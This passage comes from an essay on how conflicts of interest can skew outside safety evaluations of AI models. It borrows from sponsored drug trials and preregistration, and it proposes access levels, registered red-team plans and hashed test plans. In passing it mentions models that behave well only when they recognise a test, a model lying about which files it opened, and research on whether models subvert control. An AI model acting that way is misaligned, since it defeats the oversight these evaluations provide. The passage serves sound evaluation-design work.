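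The strictness of rules on the remaining personal ties should depend on the person's role. The person who signs the conclusion should have no shares in the developer, no job talks with it and no close relatives working there. An evaluator needs only a few such people. Someone with shares can still explain how a training system works or build a test, as long as a colleague without shares decides what the results mean. This also limits the damage from hidden bias, because conflicted experts would have the least influence over the judgments that outsiders find hardest to check. The shortage should also ease if even part of the money that Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest goes into training people.

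Anyone who commissions a test can adopt parts of the Gujarat package without waiting for a law. They can fix a fee in advance that is high enough to cover thorough work, and pay it regardless of the findings. They can sign for several tests at once, so that the evaluator doesn't have to please them to get the next one. They can let a board committee with no responsibility for the launch date choose the evaluator. They can also set aside money for a second evaluator to repeat a random fifth of the tests, and tell the first evaluator about this at the start.

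Repeating a fifth of the tests is enough to make misreporting risky for the evaluator. If ten results are misreported and each has an independent 20% chance of being repeated, the chance that none is repeated is 0.8^10, or about 11%. A single misreported result has an 80% chance of escaping, so the commissioner should always repeat any test on which the release decision depends. Repeating tests only checks work the first evaluator did, so a second evaluator has to search afresh to find anything the first missed by stopping too early.

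## Setting the scope, access and effort of the test

Even a well-paid, independently chosen evaluator can produce a misleading report if the developer decides what the test covers. The developer can cause this without altering any data, by asking an easy question or by allowing too little time and access to answer a hard one.

Trials of antipsychotic drugs show how much room a sponsor has to influence a result. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) examined trials that compared two of the newer antipsychotics directly. The researchers took the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials, replaced the drugs' names with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B", hid the doses, and asked two doctors which drug had done better. Without knowing who had paid for each trial, the doctors picked the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30 (90%), including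 19 of the 21 peer-reviewed abstracts.

Trials funded by rival companies therefore contradicted each other about the same drugs. California Healthline's *Company-Funded Drug Trials Favor Company's Treatments* reports that all five trials funded by Eli Lilly found its drug Zyprexa (olanzapine) better than Janssen's Risperdal (risperidone), while three of the four trials funded by Janssen found Risperdal better.

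### Doses, patients and outcomes

Two of the researchers then read the full reports, this time knowing the sponsors, and looked for design choices that could have helped the sponsor's drug. Some of the clearest examples were in the doses. Risperidone doses above about 8 mg a day cause more movement problems without working any better. Its manufacturer's trials used 2 to 6 mg, but some competitors' trials allowed up to 12 mg. Competitors' trials also often capped olanzapine at 15 mg, below its most effective dose of 20 mg.

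The length of a trial can matter in a similar way. Doctors have to raise the dose of some antipsychotics gradually, so patients in a short trial may spend much of it below the full dose. A competing drug that starts at full dose will look better than it would after six months.

The choice of patients can also favour one drug. Risperidone had been on the market for more than five years when companies began comparing newer drugs with it. The companies seldom reported whether they had excluded patients who had already taken risperidone without improving. If such patients enrolled, those assigned to risperidone would have received a drug already known not to work for them.

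A company can also choose an outcome it expects to win on. If its drug causes little weight gain, it can run a trial comparing weight gain with a drug known to cause a lot. Other trials aimed to show only that the new drug was not much worse than the old one, and two of them accepted a drug that kept just over 60% of the old one's effect. If the old drug lowered a symptom score by 20 points, a new drug that lowered it by about 12 could count as equivalent.

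Drug companies often don't test their drugs against competitors' drugs at all. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug.

Heres and colleagues stress that their explanation is speculative. Most of the design problems they found were subtle, and they saw no deliberate attempt to mislead. They also could not show that any of the problems had changed a result, which would have required repeating the trial without the problem. Another reason for caution is that Oostrom found that observable design features explained little of the sponsorship effect, though that estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable role for design.

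Pink Sheet's *Companies find their products are best* reports that trials of statins, which lower cholesterol, also tended to favour the sponsor's drug. In an analysis of 192 trials by Lisa Bero and colleagues, company-funded comparisons were "20 times more likely" to do so. This is probably an odds ratio. If so, and if other trials favoured the drug half the time, sponsored trials would have favoured it about 95% of the time.

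### Which questions get money

A sponsor can influence the evidence even earlier by choosing which subjects to fund. *The Science for Profit Model*, an analysis of corporate influence on science, describes industry research that may use sound methods but is bound to produce "safe" results because of its focus.

*Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* describes internal documents from 1959 to 1971 showing that the sugar industry paid for research into a vaccine against tooth decay and into enzymes that break up dental plaque. This drew attention away from eating less sugar. The individual studies could all have been honest, and a working vaccine would have been welcome. Food companies have made similar choices more recently. Fabbri and colleagues found that 40% of the projects these companies sponsored looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health,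 while 10% looked at highly processed food.

Bero told a National Academies workshop that sponsors' research agendas rarely align with public health (*Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research*, 2023). Her team reviewed 36 studies of the question, including 19 that compared research topics by funder and seven that drew on companies' internal documents.

Researchers disagree about whether this skews whole fields. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that several authors have found no significant skew in academic research. It adds that studies on both sides have relied on interviews, surveys and case studies, and that the researchers interviewed may not notice what influences them. There is much better evidence that companies fund the questions they like than that the rest of the field takes up the same questions.

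### The same choices in AI testing

The table matches each choice in an AI test with the closest technique from medicine. The middle column shows what a developer might choose if it wanted a report with mild findings.

| Choice | Convenient version | Medical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in scope | Only those the model is likely to handle well | Funding plaque research instead of sugar research |
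| Version of the model | One that differs from the model people will use | Enrolling unsuitable patients |
| Baseline | The developer's own previous model | Comparing a drug with another from the same company |
| Days | Too few to design or repeat a test | A trial too short for a drug to reach its full dose |
| Elicitation (the effort, tools and prompting used to bring out what a model can do) | A few attempts with simple prompts | Too low a dose |
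| Tools | No ability to run code or search the web | A fixed dose that no doctor would use in practice |
| Safeguards | On throughout | Counting side effects in patients who also take a medicine that suppresses them |

The baseline matters legally as well as scientifically. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, the EU Code of Practice exempts a model from independent external evaluation if it is already proven comparably safe. If each model is compared with the one before it, risk could grow a little with every model without ever triggering an outside test.

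Whether to test a model with its safeguards on or off depends on the question. Testing with them on estimates what an ordinary user can get from the model, while testing with them off estimates what someone could do after finding a jailbreak. Both are useful, but a developer that publishes only the first result makes its model look less dangerous than it will be once somebody gets past the safeguards.

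Testing only the final version also leaves gaps. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. It says that final-version tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it benefits if developers accept this argument. The point about timing still holds, because a test just before launch can't prevent an incident that has already happened.

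An evaluator that gains from alarming findings can make the opposite choices by switching off every safeguard, giving the model tools that few attackers have, and testing only the most frightening harms. It can then describe the result as the risk to the public. A record of the scope has to let readers detect this too.

### One model, several scores

Heres and colleagues would have had to repeat a whole trial to learn whether a design choice had changed its result. Repeating an AI test costs much less, so researchers can measure the effect of each choice directly.

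In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models from February 2026 on four safety benchmarks and collected 60,112 scored responses. The benchmarks measure social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise how a model works on a task. One scaffold lets the model reason and use simple tools in a loop, and another adds a second copy of the model as a critic. The third, called map-reduce, splits the question into parts, sends each part to the model in a separate call, and combines the answers. Gringras registered the main experiment in advance.

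On average, the first two scaffolds reduced the share of safe answers only slightly, from 75.9% to 75.1% and 75.0%. Map-reduce reduced it to 68.6%, a fall of 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1).

Much of that fall seems to come from how the questions were split. Most were multiple choice, and the splitting step usually dropped the answer options, so the separate calls received a different question from the one on the benchmark. When Gringras restored the options, four of the five models recovered between 40% and 91% of their losses, and the fifth recovered nothing. An evaluator who used map-reduce without checking for this would have reported the model as less safe.

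Gringras then ran a smaller experiment on the format. Five models answered 220 matched questions, once with answer options and once in their own words.

| Questions | Multiple choice | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Sycophancy, all five models | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Sycophancy, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| Sycophancy, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
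| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% |

On sycophancy, GPT-5.2's share of safe or correct answers is 15 percentage points higher than Opus 4.6's in the multiple-choice format, but 15 points lower when the models answer in their own words. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore each commission an honest test and find that its own model is better, much as Lilly and Janssen did.

Part of these gaps may come from the scoring, since a program read the multiple-choice answers while another AI model judged the free-form ones. This makes little difference to a developer picking a test, because it would be choosing the format and its scoring method together. But it means the table can't show which format is closer to how the models really behave.

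The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 0.5% for the scaffold. When models answered directly, they gave safe answers 90.8% of the time on bias, 83.5% on truthfulness, 74.5% on refusals and 33.8% on sycophancy. The simple average is about 71%. If a developer left refusals and sycophancy out of scope, the average would rise to 87% without any change in the models.

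Averages can also hide opposite effects. Map-reduce made almost no difference to sycophancy overall, but Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse with it and Meta's Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better on the same questions. Gringras concludes that evaluators should test each configuration separately and that no single combined score should decide a release.

The study has its own conflict of interest, which Gringras discloses. Opus 4.6 built most of the testing software and was also one of the models tested. Excluding its results reduces the fall under map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6.

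Gringras did not test dangerous abilities, vary the number of days, or switch safeguards on and off. The best evidence on effort is still AISI's hacking test, in which performance kept rising with the token budget. These effects probably apply to bioweapons tests too, but the results may not shift by the same 5 to 20 points.

### Access levels for the EU Code

The Code of Practice says companies should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not specify the details. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three access levels and match them, by their own reading of the Code, to three standards it mentions.

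| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Prompts and answers, the raw chain of thought, versions saved during training, a version without safety training, and the option to turn filters off | Also extra training on the evaluator's data, and the probability of each next token | Also full view of the model's internal workings |
| Information | System prompt, general facts about the training data, brief statements about internal tests, and how the safeguards work | Also detailed methods of internal tests | Also full internal reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data |
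| Business days | At least 20 | At least 20 | More than 20 |
| Standard in the Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

Deeper access mainly helps evaluators find rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt once in a thousand attempts. An evaluator who can only read answers and tries the prompt 100 times has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.999^100). An evaluator who can also see the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs can estimate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear.

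Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and models that pose little risk, AL2 for releases with a large jump in abilities, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the evaluation. They treat AL1 as the minimum under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. That may be too lenient, since the Code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) says appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, which would be AL2.

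Evaluators have often had less access than even the first level calls for. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and Apollo had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed, so they mostly find obvious problems. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no frontier company that had given an outside evaluator more than 20 business days, or full access to a closed model's internals. Apollo's later assignment at OpenAI lasts four months, but it examines training methods rather than a single model before launch.

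Time and access also depend on each other. An evaluator with five days can't read a thousand pages of internal test results, so a developer can share all of them knowing that the evaluator won't finish them.

### A record of who decided what

The commissioner, developer and evaluator should keep a written record of every decision about scope and date it before testing starts. For each decision it should state who proposed it, why, and what the evaluator would have preferred. Here is a record for an invented test of a model's hacking ability:

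| Decision | Choice | Proposed by | Reason | Evaluator's preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | Hacking only | Developer | Another team covers deception | Hacking and deception |
| Version | Final model and one from a month earlier | Evaluator | Staff already use the earlier one | Same |
| Days | 10 | Developer | Launch date | 20 |
| Elicitation | 100 million tokens per task | Evaluator | Scores were still rising at 10 million | Same |
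| Tools | Can run code, no internet | Both | Avoids harm to real systems | Same |
| Safeguards | Off, then on | Evaluator | Each answers a different question | Same |
| Internal access | No token probabilities | Developer | Could reveal the model's design | Three days' access at the developer's office |

Any single row here could be reasonable. A reader should worry if the developer proposed every limit that makes danger harder to find, or if its reasons change from one test to the next. The last column matters most, because a report that says only "we tested the model for ten days" leaves out that the evaluator asked for 20. A conflicted evaluator might write "same" in every row to avoid annoying the client, so a second evaluator should review the choices before the test begins.

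#### Effort the evaluator directs

The evaluator should be able to spend part of the test on any topic it chooses without the developer's approval, subject to basic security rules. A fifth of the time, or four days out of 20, seems a sensible starting point, though no study supports that exact figure. The evaluator needs enough of this time to follow up a strange result but must still be able to finish the agreed tests.

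METR has a similar arrangement at OpenAI, where it sets its own priorities within one large training run. The evaluator should still report how it used its free days, because it could quietly spend them on harmless topics.

#### A minimum elicitation budget

Before the test, the parties should agree on the minimum effort the evaluator will make: how many tokens and attempts per task, which tools, and how many hours of expert work on prompts. According to another summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the Code already calls for elicitation that matches what people misusing the model could do, and lists extra computing power, scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning among the ways to achieve this.

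Heres and colleagues suggested that a company testing a competitor's drug should ask the competitor to propose the dose, because the competitor knows the drug best and wants it to do well. AI developers also know their models best, but they want low scores on dangerous tasks and high scores on the coding and science benchmarks they advertise. A useful rule would therefore require tests of dangerous abilities to use at least as many tokens, attempts and tools as the developer used for its advertised scores.

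A budget also needs a rule for when to stop. The evaluator could keep doubling the number of tokens until performance levels off. If the money runs out first, the evaluator should report the result as a lower bound and say that performance was still rising.

#### What nobody tested

The report should state what the test left out next to the main finding, in equally plain words. For the invented test, it might read: "The evaluator found no ability to break into well-defended networks in ten days. It did not test deception or attacks with internet access, and takes no view on them."

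A list of everything nobody tested would be endless, so a commissioner needs a way to limit it. Apollo Research proposes building evaluations around the developer's own safety claims and trying to verify or refute each one. The commissioner can limit the list to those claims and mark each one tested, partly tested or untested. If a developer says its model can't help much with bioweapons and the evaluator had no biologist, readers will see that nobody outside the company checked the claim.

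The developer has to allow all this to be published. In its open letter on embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum calls for openness about the evaluators' methods, access and terms, and asks the companies to help provide it.

### Security and cost

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. A version without safety training could help a malicious evaluator carry out a cyberattack, and leaked notes on how to get past a filter would be useful to criminals. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Testing also takes employees' time and can delay a launch, and the model may change so much during a 20-day test that the result no longer applies to the version the company releases.

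Charnock and colleagues think developers can deal with most of this. Evaluators can work through a controlled connection or at the developer's office, so the model never leaves the developer's servers. Temporary accounts can expire automatically, logs can record what each person opened, and a single contact person can save other employees' time. Most of these measures come from other industries, but some of the newer technical ones are still awkward to use, so the evidence supports little more than calling the problems "likely" solvable. AL2 seems a reasonable demand now, while developers have a better case for refusing AL3 to a small evaluator with weak security.

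Security is a strong reason to restrict who sees the model's internal workings, but a poor one for leaving deception out of scope, testing for five days instead of 20, or capping the number of tokens. Those limits save money or keep a launch on schedule. Cost is a legitimate reason too, and independent tests aren't necessarily better when money is short. In the nine antipsychotic trials without company funding, some groups had as few as nine patients, too few to detect most differences between drugs.

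A developer with a sound reason for a narrow test should be able to record that reason, describing the sensitive part in general terms if the details would help an attacker. It should also accept a conclusion limited to what the evaluator tested. For example, if security rules stopped the evaluator from turning off the filters, the evaluator can report that the filters withstood ten days of testing, but not that the model is safe without them.

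## Registering the test plan in advance

A record of scope decisions shows who limited a test, but not whether the evaluator later changed what counted as a result. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 1% of a certain kind of prompt. A batch of 100 such prompts has a 37% chance of producing no dangerous answers. An evaluator who runs five batches has a 90% chance of getting at least one batch with none, and could report only that batch by saying the others had "setup problems". This needn't be dishonest, since setups do fail and the evaluator may look harder for faults after a bad result.

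Medicine's remedy is registration. Researchers record and date a study's questions, methods and outcome measures before anyone knows the results, so readers can later compare the report with the plan.

### The journals' rule and the US law

A 1997 US law created a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, and required researchers to register trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. Stronger pressure to register came from journals. In September 2004, after evidence that companies had kept unfavourable antidepressant trials from being published, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began in July 2005 or later, and trials already under way had until September 2005 to register. Deborah Zarin and colleagues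 at ClinicalTrials.gov reported that the registry grew from 13,153 trials in May 2005 to 22,714 in October.

A second US law, passed in 2007, extended mandatory registration to most drug and device trials other than the first small safety studies. It also required sponsors to post a summary of the results, usually within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. Sponsors who don't comply risk fines of up to $10,000 a day.

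### Heart trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, found that large trials became much less likely to show a benefit around the time registration arrived. They collected 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart and circulatory disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 later trials (8%).

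Researchers registered all of the later trials before publication but none of the earlier ones. Seven of the earlier papers didn't specify a main outcome. Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one, so researchers could have claimed success in almost half of them if they had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards.

This makes registration a plausible cause, but Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their study can't establish it. Registration and publication date coincide exactly in their sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the data equally well. Ordinary heart care was improving, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Tougher comparison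 treatments are a less likely explanation, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo.

The main outcomes changed too. By a rough count of the trials that Kaplan and Irvin list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials and 4 of the 25 later ones had a surrogate as the main outcome, such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery. Surrogates are usually easier to improve than survival, but the move away from them explains little of the drop in trials that found a benefit. Among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, the share that found a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

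The results from both periods also look unusual compared with those of other very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 such trials, and 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

The change also doesn't measure a sponsorship effect, because all 55 trials had the same government funder. Drug companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which found fewer benefits than the earlier ones, and the earlier papers often didn't report whether companies had helped. Kaplan and Irvin found no link between company support and a significant benefit, but only two later trials lacked such support, so they had little chance of detecting one.

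Comparing registered and unregistered trials from the same period avoids the problem with dates. *Association between trial registration and positive study findings* (Odutayo et al., 2017) compared 1,122 such trials and found that registered ones were 0.87 times as likely to report a positive result (95% interval 0.78 to 0.98). If 60% of unregistered trials were positive, about 52% of registered ones would be. That gap is much smaller than the one between 57% and 8%, and part of it may exist because careful researchers are more likely to register.

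### Outcome switching and missing results

Registration only helps if researchers keep to the plan or say where they departed from it. Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes from those registered without saying so. It matters because trials measure many outcomes, and some can appear to show an effect by chance. If a treatment does nothing and each of 12 outcomes has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 46%. Real outcomes tend to be correlated, which lowers that figure, but it is still well above 5%.

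*Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) examined 323 trials from leading journals a few years after the journals' rule took effect. Researchers had adequately registered only 147 of them. In 31% of those, the published main outcome differed from the registered one. Mathieu and colleagues could judge the effect of the change in 23 cases, and in 19 of them it favoured a statistically significant result.

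The problem persisted in leading medical journals a decade after the rule. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five of them published over six weeks in late 2015. All five had endorsed guidelines that require authors to declare any change to a trial's planned outcomes.

| What the researchers planned or added | Number | How the papers handled it |
|---|---|---|
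| Planned main outcomes | 97 | 76% correctly reported as main outcomes |
| Planned secondary outcomes | 818 | 55% reported |
| New outcomes not declared as new | 365 | About five per trial |

Goldacre and colleagues found undeclared differences in 58 of the trials (87%), but this figure includes differences in minor secondary outcomes. More seriously, 13 trials (19%) left out a planned main outcome. An earlier review that they cite pooled 27 studies and found a difference in the main outcome in a median of 31% of trials, the same share as Mathieu and colleagues found.

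Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. The *New England Journal* said it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report, and another journal suggested that switching outcomes is acceptable if it doesn't affect a study's main results. The team also added two outcomes to its own study after it had begun, but it declared both, which is all the guidelines require.

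Checking one trial against its registered plan took between one and seven hours. Someone has to be paid to do the same for an AI evaluation, because otherwise a registered plan mostly just makes the report look rigorous. The commissioner should name that person before the test begins.

Some sponsors also fail to report results at all. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito and colleagues, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due under the 2007 law. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of the trials and at any point for 64%. Companies complied better than universities and other non-government sponsors, and organisations that ran many trials complied best.

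Companies have staff for this paperwork and more to lose by annoying the regulator, even though the regulator had not yet fined anyone for a late result. Their good record is consistent with the Cochrane review, in which sponsored trials also did well on the standard quality checks. Those checks can't catch an unfair comparison. Registration would make such a comparison visible, but wouldn't prevent it.

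### Accepting a study before its results

Some journals go further and offer registered reports. Reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect any data, and the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. The researchers then have much less reason to make a disappointing result look better.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. The format accounts for only part of this gap, because many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, often ones that people already doubted. Still, researchers in almost every field guess right less than 96% of the time, so some kind of selection must have shaped the ordinary papers.

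Reviewing the plan also makes it harder to cheat by registering a study that has already finished. Carro, Burnell and colleagues point out in *PREP-Eval* that researchers can't easily accept even a small change to the method if the data already exist. A commissioner could apply this by letting the second evaluator who reviews the scope request changes to the plan as well.

### AI evaluations with registered plans

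Registration is rare in AI safety testing, and Gringras calls it "virtually non-existent". For the scaffolding study, one of the exceptions, Gringras registered the hypotheses, scoring rules and main statistical model on the Open Science Framework, a public archive that dates each plan.

One registered rule was that any difference within 2 percentage points would count as too small to matter. The share of safe answers fell slightly under two of the scaffolds, and these drops were statistically significant but well within that margin. Without the rule, researchers could have emphasized either the significance or the small size of the drops, depending on whether they wanted an alarming or a reassuring result.

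The study departed from its plan in several places. The questions registered as a test of sycophancy turned out to test factual knowledge about AI models, so Gringras introduced new questions in an addendum and kept the old ones as a control. Gringras also added a sixth model and replaced the registered statistical model. In a follow-up experiment, Gringras reused questions although its plan called for new ones, and did not run the planned statistical tests. The paper reports these changes, so readers can give less weight to the affected parts.

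Without a registered test plan, researchers can substantially change their findings through their choice of scoring method. Gringras used an AI model to judge whether answers were refusals. A simple keyword search would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

AISI says it registers its evaluations internally. Its staff write, review and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they start work on the model. The plan covers the risk, the tasks, the baselines, the scoring and the headline claims staff expect to make. It includes guidelines for elicitation, but not the final prompts and settings, which testers can only tune once they have the model. AISI does this partly to save time, since a launch may be imminent when testers get access. Registering the plan should also reduce bias, but outsiders can't check the report against it because they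 never see it.

Apollo Research has disclosed less detail, but it did so publicly and in advance. It announced four questions for its assignment at OpenAI: whether training encourages models to subvert control, whether evaluations can elicit such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The announcement sets no thresholds, so it falls short of a registered plan, but readers will notice if the final report omits any of the questions.

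Official guidance helps red-teamers less than other evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, wrote *Best Practice* for outside evaluators. It recommends setting objectives before a test and documenting each later change to the method, the reason for it and its effect, but it covers automated tests and expressly excludes red-teaming. Carro and colleagues include red-teaming among their worked examples, but they say their protocol does not suit purely exploratory work or very short timelines.

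AISI's practice largely resolves the concern about time, because an evaluator can write most of a plan before getting access to any particular model, but exploration is a harder problem.

### Planning an open-ended search

A red-teamer can register in advance how much effort they will spend looking, when they will stop, and what they will do with anything they find. They can't list every prompt, because each attempt depends on how the model answered the last one.

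A jailbreak that a colleague can reproduce is real even if nobody planned to look for it, whereas an unexpected benefit on one of a drug trial's twelve outcomes may well be luck. In red-teaming, the plan matters more for claims that depend on the whole test, such as "we found nothing serious" or "the model often does this". With a registered plan, an evaluator who wants to please the developer can't quietly drop a batch of bad results, and one who wants attention can't run 10,000 attempts and present the worst answer as typical.

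The invented hacking test had a stage with the safeguards on. A registered plan for that stage might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim under test | The safeguards stop ordinary users from getting serious help with hacking |
| Threat | A beginner with a paid account and no inside knowledge |
| Model version | The release candidate, by exact label and date; if the developer changes it, repeat the fixed prompts |
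| Attack budget | 3,000 fixed prompts, once each; then four testers for five days of open search |
| Stopping rule | Use the whole budget, even after a success; stop early only if continuing could harm someone |
| Severity scale | 0: refusal or harmless answer; 1: help that a web search finds within an hour; 2: help that saves a skilled attacker hours; 3: a working attack that a beginner could run |
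| Reporting threshold | Report every result at level 2 or 3 that recurs at least once in 20 repeats; give a count of the rest |
| Meaning of a clean result | Harmful answers to prompts like the fixed ones are probably rarer than 1 in 1,000; no conclusion about other attacks |
| Unplanned discoveries | Go in a separate log, whatever their subject |

The first row matters because a test that supports one claim can be useless for another. OpenAI also thinks the most useful reports state which claim the setup was designed to test. For a test of safeguards, the AI Security Institute has published a template of concrete questions that could be added as rows.

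#### The attack budget

The figure of 3,000 prompts comes from a calculation in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026). If a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, the chance that 299 independent prompts produce no harmful answers is just under 5%, since 0.99^299 is about 0.0495. If the rate is 0.1%, the same standard requires 2,995 prompts. AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, has 520, so a model with a 0.1% rate would have a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers on it.

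The calculation is valid only if the prompts are independent, and 3,000 rewordings of one request are not. It also fails if the model recognises the test and behaves well throughout, because thousands of clean answers may then reflect a single decision.

Open search is harder to budget. Kaur argues that a failed attack is informative only if the attack would probably have succeeded against an unsafe model and failed against a safe one. If a team's methods break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, the team is nine times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one, so its failure is decent evidence of safety. A passive set of prompts would need roughly 4,400 attempts to provide equally strong evidence about whether a model's harm rate is 1 in 1,000 or half that. But if the team's methods also break 85% of safe models, failure is only 1.5 times as likely against a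 safe model as against an unsafe one, and provides very little evidence of safety.

These percentages are illustrative and were not measured from real red teams. Kaur works for the research arm of a security company, which may benefit from an argument for skilled attacks over standard benchmarks, but the arithmetic is easy to check. An evaluator could estimate its own percentages by trying its methods on one model with known weaknesses and one that has held up well. It could then register both results before the main test.

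#### Stopping, severity and thresholds

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red-team exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears. Stopping there shows that a failure is possible, but not how common it is or whether more testing would have found a worse one. Continuing only while the results look bad, or only while they look good, would bias the findings in one direction or the other. A fixed testing period avoids both biases. If testers are following a promising lead on the last day, they can ask for more time, provided that the report separates what they found before and after the extension.

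The same paper notes that red-team reports rarely compare a model's help with what people could do using ordinary tools such as web search. This is why level 1 on the scale refers to an hour of searching. The plan should set aside time for someone to do that search. Without the search, an evaluator could call the same answer "available online" or "dangerous" depending on who was paying.

The reporting threshold needs similar care. Requiring an attack to work in two of five repeats would exclude more than half of the attacks that work 30% of the time. Those attacks are dangerous because an attacker can try again. Requiring a single success in 20 repeats is a better test, because it has an 88% chance of catching an attack that works only 10% of the time.

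#### The log of unplanned discoveries

Strict plans could make red-teaming worse if testers ignored anything outside them. A tester checking whether a model will help with hacking might notice it lying about which files it had opened. The tester should record the time, what they were doing, what happened and whether it recurred, then decide whether to use part of the open search to investigate it.

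The report should include these discoveries under a separate heading and apply the same severity scale where it fits. They can show that the model is capable of a behavior, but not how often it occurs, because nobody counted the occasions when it didn't. The log should also record abandoned leads and discarded runs, with reasons, since a conflicted evaluator could otherwise leave an awkward result out of the report unnoticed.

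The testers still need to describe the circumstances of the test afterwards. *Audit Cards* (2025) lists six kinds of context to report, including the auditor's identity, the resources and access available, and how others reviewed the work. Testers can fill in most of an audit card from the plan and add only what changed.

### Sealing the plan

Criminals could learn from a public plan which attacks experts consider promising. The developer could also use it to train the model on the test, which would improve the results without making the model much safer. Carro and colleagues allow plans to stay private or go only to secure third parties, but the public cannot tell whether someone later edited a private plan.

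A hash solves most of this problem. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, which for the common function SHA-256 is 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Its designers intended that nobody should be able to work back from the string to the file, or construct a second file that produces the same string. The evaluator can therefore publish the string without revealing the plan:

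1. The evaluator finishes the plan, adds a long random code to the file and calculates the hash.
2. It posts the hash on a public site that records the date, before the developer opens access to the model.
3. It gives a copy of the plan to a trusted outsider, such as a government institute.
4. After the test, that outsider recalculates the hash, compares the plan with the report and publishes a list of the differences.

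Without the random code, an outsider who knew that the plan followed a standard form and named one of 20 viruses could hash all 20 versions and see which one matched.

Hashing each row of the plan separately, with its own random code, is better still, because the evaluator can then publish the attack budget, the stopping rule and the reporting threshold after the test while keeping the threat details secret. Any reader could confirm that those three entries hadn't changed.

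A hash can't prove that only one plan existed. An evaluator could post five hashes in obscure places and later reveal the plan that suited the results, so the contract should name one registry and allow one hash per test, with numbered amendments. A hash also can't prove that testing hadn't already started, but the developer's access logs can. No dedicated registry for AI evaluations seems to exist yet, and Carro and colleagues say the field will need one. The Open Science Framework already accepts dated plans that stay hidden until the people who filed them release them. The contract should say who will open the plan and when, because the evaluator may prefer to keep it hidden if the report departs from it.

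## Grading and wording the findings

Even when a sealed plan records what an evaluator promised to count, two honest people can count it differently, or agree on the count and describe it in very different words. One grader may treat a half-answered question about malware as harmless, while another treats it as real help. If the harm rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, an evaluator can accurately write that it "doubled" or that it "stayed below 1%".

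### Blinded assessment

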